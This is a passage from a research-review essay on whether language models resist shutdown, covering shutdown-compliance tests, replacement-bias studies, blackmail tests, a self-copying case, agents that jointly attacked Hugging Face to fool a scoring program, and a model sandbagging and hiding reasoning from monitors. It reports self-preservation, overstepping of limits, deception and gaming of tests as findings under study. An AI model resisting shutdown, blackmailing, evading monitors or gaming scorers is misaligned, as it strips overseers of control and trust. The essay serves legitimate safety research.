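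The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. The worse action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios. The researchers held back a second set to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

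| Training text | Chose the worse action, matching questions | Chose the worse action, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects what it predicts an AI assistant will do. The size of the harmful effect is harder to judge, because a model choosing at random would pick the worse action 50% of the time. The 45% from ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of a preference for bad behaviour, and the rise to 51% could mean only that the model's choices became closer to random. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence of an effect, since random choice would not produce it.

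Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the worse action 34% of the time, while the one exposed to text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. Even the model exposed to text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Filtering out all text about badly behaved AI may therefore be a worse precaution than it seems.

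These scores combine self-preservation with deception, flattery and power-seeking. The filter also left in what people write about their own survival. The experiment therefore shows that models imitate the AI systems they read about, which is a narrower claim than Masumori and Ikegami's. Testing their claim would require removing human reasoning about survival from the training text. That would probably leave little text, because such reasoning appears even in chicken recipes.

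Researchers disagree about when the text has to change. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in only the last 1% of pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections in an assistant's voice into about a tenth of the training documents. Training on the reflections from the start improved models' choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but adding them only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in one with 3 billion weights. The two groups used different documents and tests, which may explain the disagreement.

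After tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that the further training it gave Claude at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on documents about the company's principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved Claude's conduct even in tests that looked nothing like the stories. This result fits Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove it, because good examples might help whatever the cause of the blackmail.

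### What later training changes

Survival behaviour may not come only from pretraining. If it did, models that share their pretraining should all show it to about the same degree. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning on human ratings made models more likely to say they would avoid shutdown. The models in that study are long obsolete, and what they said may differ from what they would do.

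*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) examines models' recommendations instead of asking them about their preferences. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system but replacing it when it played the replacement, although the scores were the same both times.

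The models often reversed their judgement depending on whether they played the current system or its replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 77.7% of scenarios across the 23 models, and 13 of them exceeded 40%. Many invented costs of switching when they played the current system, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. The reversals were most common when the two systems' scores were close.

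Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B share the same pretraining. The version trained to answer directly reversed itself in 76.6% of scenarios, while the version trained to reason at length first did so in 33.2%. The difference must come from the later training or from the extra reasoning it encourages. Switching on extra reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B cut the rate from 85.6% to 41.6%, so reasoning alone can have a large effect. The researchers warn that models may also use the extra reasoning to work out that they are being tested.

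Later training can also produce this behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to argue against its own shutdown or replacement by citing the knowledge and unfinished work that would be lost. The researchers then tested it in 36 new scenarios. In one, a user repeatedly asked for a short note about a technical incident, and the model kept recommending that the company continue running it. It argued openly and did not refuse to work or deceive anyone.

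Nobody seems to have published a matched experiment in which agents trained with and without human text face the same threat. The simulated prey that came to fear predators had no human text, but they did evolve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a theoretical route to survival behaviour that needs neither human text nor evolution. A reward-trained agent usually learns to estimate how much reward each situation will lead to, and the paper examines an agent that mistakes this estimate for the reward itself.

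Suppose a robot earns 10 points for switching itself off in a cupboard at night. Training might teach it that standing at the cupboard door is worth 9 points, because the 10 points are only one step away. If the robot counts the 9 as a reward, it can collect 9 points at every step by standing at the door, so it never goes in. It would stay on because of the reward its designers offered for switching off, without having imitated anybody.

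### A drive, or a character with one

If a model learns from human writing to plead for its life, some researchers would say it has acquired a drive to survive, and others that it is playing a character who has one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the second view, in which a pretrained model is a simulator that can produce characters such as a knowledgeable doctor or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the rest.

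Marks and colleagues support this view with behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", which the model completed with "making paperclips". This is the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal, and Claude's later training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

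The Next Web (2026) explains the blackmail tests in the same way. The set-up resembled stories about cornered machines, so the model produced what usually comes next in those stories.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has aims apart from those of the assistant character. The model could be like an operating system that runs the assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. It could also be a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that plays the assistant for its own reasons.

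If the wish to survive belongs to the character a model is playing, it should disappear when the model plays somebody who is content to be switched off, whereas a wish that belongs to the model itself should leave traces in every role. The role-swap test mostly supports the first explanation. The models defended an imaginary system they had been told to play, and a minute later most were ready to replace it. A drive to keep their own weights in use would not explain either response.

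Changes in wording also reduced reversals. In the direct-answering Qwen model, an instruction to accept replacement cut them from 76.6% to 32.1%, and describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one cut them to 67.9%. In the reasoning version, the instruction cut reversals from 33.2% to 3.2%, and the description cut them to 16.7%.

However, the models were biased mainly when they played the system under threat, so they weren't simply arguing for whichever role they were given. When Migliarini and colleagues asked them for a neutral judgement between two outside systems, their answers mostly agreed with those they gave as the replacement. The bias could be a trace of a more general drive, or the models could have picked it up from training text in which people usually fight harder to keep a job than to get one.

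Another test is whether a model behaves differently when it thinks the threat is real. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was knowingly acting out a story for its examiners. It doesn't rule out role-play in a wider sense, because characters in a story also behave as if their danger is real.

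The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence for self-preservation weakly positive, but says it can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from patterns triggered by the scenario. Both studies it assesses used acute, dramatic threats, and neither looked for quieter behaviour, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources long before any danger. Such behaviour would be better evidence of a drive because it would appear without dramatic cues to prompt it.

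The dispute matters to an operator who wants to switch a model off only if it helps predict what the model will do. A character that appears in every conversation and protects itself in most of them has a drive in the sense used here, even if the model could play other characters. The model's commands have the same effect on a computer whether or not it is playing a part.

### Human-like behaviour besides survival

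Emotional behaviour is better documented than survival behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing *Pokémon*, and that its decisions got worse when it did. Gemini models have also expressed extreme distress over difficult programming tasks. Training seems unlikely to reward panic that makes a model play worse, so imitation of people under pressure is a better explanation.

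Some models also seem to favour their own product family. When Migliarini and colleagues had models compare real systems under their own names, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the researchers judged Claude's scores stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude accepted nearly any replacement, including some that scored lower than it did, so its low rate of reversals may reflect deference more than good judgement. The researchers can't tell whether the preference comes from what the models read about product families or from deliberate tuning.

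There is much less evidence for a drive to dominate. GPT-4o agents killed for energy in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, but there was no rank to win, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have sought it.

Learning from human writing also doesn't guarantee human motives. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how people and models choose what to practise when nobody sets them a goal. The models chose differently, and telling them to act like human participants made little difference. This may be because people write much more about what they did than about how they decided what to try next.

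### Neither an accident nor a decision

Survival behaviour learned from human writing is a predictable result of training rather than luck, even though nobody designs it. Similarly, a child who grows up in Glasgow will almost certainly have a Glasgow accent. Training rewards accurate prediction, and the text contains so much self-protection that a model which failed to learn it would predict badly. How often a finished assistant protects itself depends heavily on its later training.

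Boudry's two exceptions, deliberate design and blind natural selection, don't cover survival behaviour learned from human writing. A machine that learns this way needs no evolutionary history of its own, because the people whose writing it learns from evolved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, names imitation among the training methods that could leave AI agents with goals people don't want. It also says that well-meaning people might deliberately give a machine a self-preservation goal because they want a more human-like companion. That would be a design decision, whereas a model can pick up fear from novels without anyone deciding that it should.

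Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. Developers can still influence which humans and machines the assistant resembles. Tice and colleagues did so by changing about 1% of the training text. A developer who knows this and leaves the text unchanged hasn't designed the resulting behaviour, but can hardly call it unforeseeable.

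## Language models told they will be switched off

In 2025, several research groups told language models that they were about to be switched off or replaced, and recorded what the models did. Landymore reports in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* that Bengio sees signs of self-preservation in such experiments and considers this a reason not to give AI systems rights, since people might then lose the power to shut them down. Landymore thinks it more likely that the models were repeating patterns from their training data and following instructions badly. The results are consistent with both views, because adding a sentence to the instructions could change a model from resisting nearly every time to never resisting.

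### An unfinished list of maths problems

Palisade Research, an American group that tests the behaviour of AI agents, gave thirteen models maths problems to solve, which they had to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

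In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Models generate text partly at random, so runs with the same prompt can differ, but this randomness explains very little of a result that occurs in about nine of every ten runs.

Palisade then varied the instructions. A sentence in the user's message telling the model to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the current task left its rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that this instruction took priority over any other.

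Thorstad doesn't find the original rates surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that the experiment covers a single task in which resistance harmed nobody. He adds that the resistance comes largely from Grok 4, and that the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. His point about Grok 4 is fair for the runs in which the user's message asked for compliance, but not for the original runs, in which GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

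Palisade also found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, since developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. In Palisade's tests, another OpenAI model, o4-mini, resisted in 23.4% of runs with the instruction in the system prompt, according to a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety.

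### The Google DeepMind reanalysis

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, suspected that the models' instructions did not make clear which of them took priority. They rebuilt the test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran it 1,000 times in each condition and read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted.

| What the model faced | Runs in which it complied at once |
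|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning and a request to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because the team counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately. If the model tried to hand in its finished answers first, the team counted the run as a failure. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

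When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its work. It had already solved some problems but hadn't submitted the answers, so the shutdown would waste them. The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each in the last three conditions, and both complied every time.

A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the same is true of a model that resisted in about 0.6% of them. Finding no cases therefore rules out frequent resistance under these instructions, but not a rate of one in 1,000.

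The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour more simply than a survival drive does. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for this. A model that valued its own survival should have objected most to a permanent wipe, and should have objected whether or not it had finished its maths.

The third row is harder to interpret because the new instructions changed two things, and these runs can't separate their effects. The instructions gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep requesting problems. The team added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The team also acknowledged that a mild preference for self-preservation might exist, but thought this set-up was too sensitive to wording to measure it.

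BlueDot's replication, a one-week project from December 2025, supports the main result. In 100 runs with Palisade's wording, o4-mini resisted about 15% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 22%. In another 100 runs with wording like DeepMind's, it never resisted, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. BlueDot calls the difference between 15% and Palisade's 23.4% "not unexpected", given the small sample. But Palisade's figure lies slightly outside the confidence interval, so some small difference in set-up may also have mattered.

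### What a clear instruction proves

A critic of the reanalysis replied that instrumental convergence predicts these results. A model with an unfinished task has a reason to stay on, but current models also give great weight to explicit instructions, so a firm enough instruction outweighs that reason without removing it. For the coffee robot, the instruction would be like a penalty larger than the gain from pressing the button. The critic expected such instructions to fail in the long run, because developers can't list every unwanted action that might help with a task.

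A member of the DeepMind team answered that a goal a model takes from its instructions differs importantly from one it carries from one conversation to the next. Whoever writes the instructions can limit the first kind, for example by saying that shutdown always takes priority, but the second might persist despite that instruction. The critic doubted that the difference mattered much, since a model that worked out in every conversation that staying on was useful would behave much like one that always had that goal.

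The critic is right that the behaviour could be equally common either way, but the difference affects what operators can do about it. If the reason to stay on comes only from the task, operators can remove it by finishing the task, cancelling it or giving shutdown priority. The experiments show these remedies working on several models from 2025. They don't show what happens when nobody has thought to add an instruction giving shutdown priority, as in Palisade's original runs.

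### "Nothing else matters"

Instructions can also encourage a model to resist shutdown. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server, and said that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine traced the details to transcripts from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and found that Hinton had left out the prompt the chatbot had been given.

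The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy worldwide over the long term and to achieve this goal "at all cost," adding that "Nothing else matters." A company email then announced that the chatbot would be replaced because the company no longer wanted to pursue this goal. The email also contained the information the chatbot needed to copy itself. When Quanta Magazine asked Hinton why he had told the story as he did, he said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

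The prompt makes the result much less informative about what the chatbot would do without it. A model that takes "nothing else matters" literally will ignore every penalty for resisting, and so will protect itself whether or not it has a drive to survive. To measure an existing tendency, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without the instruction and report how often the model resisted in each case.

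Quanta Magazine found a similar omission in a well-known story about GPT-4, which lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out robots. The researchers had instructed it to hire a human, supplied an account and a false name, and reminded it of its plan when it lost track. OpenAI's published summary didn't mention any of this help.

The criticism is sound for these two tests but doesn't apply to Palisade's, which asked models only to solve maths problems. Quanta Magazine also concludes that there is no reason to fear a will to live in AI systems unless people tell them to have one. This is only partly reassuring, because an impatient manager could easily write "at all costs" in an ordinary instruction.

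### The threat of replacement

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models from several developers in a similar scenario, with 100 runs for each. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%. The models had been told to pursue a goal that the company was about to abandon, so blackmail could have been a way to protect that goal. But some models still used blackmail when Anthropic removed this conflict and left only the threat of replacement. Task completion explains this result less well than it explains Palisade's, since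 a robot told to fetch coffee has no reason to object if another robot will fetch it.

The high rates don't measure how often blackmail would occur in a real office, because the researchers put the secret and the threat in the same inbox and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The simplest explanation is that Claude behaves better when it suspects a test, in which case tests underestimate the problem. However, Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else in Claude's reasoning may have led it both to treat the emails as real and to act on them.

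Suspicion of a test can have the opposite effect in Palisade's set-up. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but 89% of them included this reasoning. If a model treats getting past the shutdown as the real challenge, it will resist in order to pass the test.

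### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests several times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

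These claims are encouraging, but they concern alignment in general. They don't show how often either model resists shutdown, and the rates from 2025 can't be used as a substitute. OpenAI also revised its card six days after publication to stress that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise when they are being evaluated.

Reading a model's reasoning, which greatly helped the DeepMind team, may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors.

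Even an up-to-date rate for one test would not be the probability that a model resists shutdown. That probability also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs:

P(resistance) = the sum, over all situations, of P(situation) × P(resistance | situation)

Suppose a model resists shutdown only when the shutdown interrupts its task and its instructions don't cover the conflict, and that it resists 90% of the time in those cases. If one shutdown in 1,000 is of this kind, the overall rate of resistance is 0.09%, or 900 cases in every million shutdowns. The experiments estimate the last term of the formula for a few situations that researchers chose because they expected trouble, but they don't estimate how common those situations are.

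### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

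METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the agents' records. They had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label each agent's stated reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
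|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A reset of the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Survival isn't among the reasons. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program into passing them. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, so some may be wrong, and they cover only what the agents wrote down. But a widespread concern with staying alive would probably have shown up in this much text.

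The agents' conduct supports the same conclusion. Some experiments risked ending the run of the agent that carried them out, and the other agents recruited volunteers. One agent went ahead after the others asked it to accept "permadeath". Another had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance of success, but concluded "Sacrifice rational." Agents near the end of their budgets also passed their notes to others. The agent that started the message board gave its findings to a newer agent with the same task and more time.

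An agent with a strong drive to preserve its own run would be unlikely to behave like this, but one that wanted to pass its test might. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to gain by continuing, much like the coffee robot after it has delivered its only cup. They also often mentioned the benefit to their "peers" in their reasoning, which a wish to pass their own tests doesn't explain.

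The sacrifices are weaker evidence about whether the model, as opposed to a single run, has a survival goal. When an agent's run ended, the model's weights remained and hundreds of other agents kept working. An agent that identified with the weights and the other agents could have given up its own run without thinking that anything had died. METR did not investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so the incident is not enough to determine whether the model has such a goal.

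This evidence counts against treating survival as the main thing to look for. Two thirds of the agents in the sample sought shared infrastructure or credentials, much as Omohundro predicted machines would seek resources. They became dangerous while pursuing a test score, apparently without trying to save themselves.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed five overlapping explanations for why models resist shutdown in tests. A model may resist because it is trying to finish its task, misunderstands which instruction takes priority, imitates what people do in such situations, values its own survival, or is reacting to being tested. The explanations predict different results if researchers change the situation.

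| Explanation | If no task remains | If instructions clearly permit shutdown | If another system is to be switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Resistance stops | It falls if permission outweighs the task | It continues if the task needs that system |
| Ambiguous instructions | Resistance stops | It stops | It continues if the same conflict arises |
| Imitation | It continues if the scene still suggests a struggle to survive | It depends on the character the scene suggests | It continues if the character would protect others |
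| Survival goal | It continues | It continues unless obedience matters more | It stops, unless the model benefits from that system |
| Awareness of a test | It depends on what the model thinks the test is for | The same | The same |

The survival row is based on the assumption that the model would rank survival fairly high. Di Paolo, the cognitive scientist who thinks a system must maintain itself to care about anything, has a stricter standard. He told Quanta Magazine that a system that really cared about existing would put its existence before anybody's task. Such a robot might respond to work that could overheat it by asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow. A model that risks its existence to finish a list of maths problems doesn't meet this standard, because it puts the task first.

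Existing results give partial evidence about why models resist shutdown. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting when they had no task left and when clear instructions gave shutdown priority, as expected if they had resisted to finish a task or because their instructions were ambiguous. Grok 4's 67% resistance rate after a fairly clear instruction fits ambiguity less well, though the model may have given great weight to its task. Blackmail without a conflict over goals is hard to attribute to either cause and fits imitation or a survival goal better.

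The last column has received much less attention. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects findings that models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. If a model protects another model as readily as itself, its behaviour in the ordinary shutdown test is poor evidence that it values its own survival. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, urged some of their peers to end their own runs for the benefit of the rest.

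### An experiment to tell them apart

Most studies so far have changed one or two conditions at a time, using different scenarios and counting methods. A single experiment could vary three conditions independently: whether the task is unfinished, whether the instructions explicitly permit shutdown, and whether the shutdown affects the model or another system. Each model should be tested on all eight combinations, with the same task and the same opportunities to interfere.

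The other system should be one whose shutdown would also interrupt the work, such as a separate program that supplies the maths problems. If a model with an unfinished task resisted in 90% of runs whether it or the other program was to be switched off, task completion or ambiguity would explain the result without any special concern for itself. If it resisted in 90% of runs when it was the target and 10% when the other program was, the task could account for only a small part of its behaviour.

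The most informative comparison is between the two cases in which the task is complete and the instructions permit shutdown. The model has no work left to protect and no conflicting instructions to misunderstand, so resisting only when it would itself be switched off would suggest either a survival goal or the imitation of one. The difference in resistance rates might be small. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each case to distinguish reliably between rates of 1% and 2%, many more than in most published tests.

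To separate imitation from a survival goal, the researchers would need to change the experiment further. They could describe the same shutdown once in the style of a dry maintenance notice and once in the style of a thriller. A model that was following a familiar story should resist mainly in the thriller version, while one that valued its survival should resist in both, because the consequences are the same. They could also compare models pretrained on different texts, as Tice and colleagues did for behaviour in general.

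None of this would help much if the models recognised the experiment and changed their behaviour in all eight cases. Records from ordinary use would be less affected by this problem. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and users of such systems presumably interrupt unfinished work every day. A developer with these records could count how often a model kept going after a user told it to stop, and compare runs where it had finished its task with runs where it had not.
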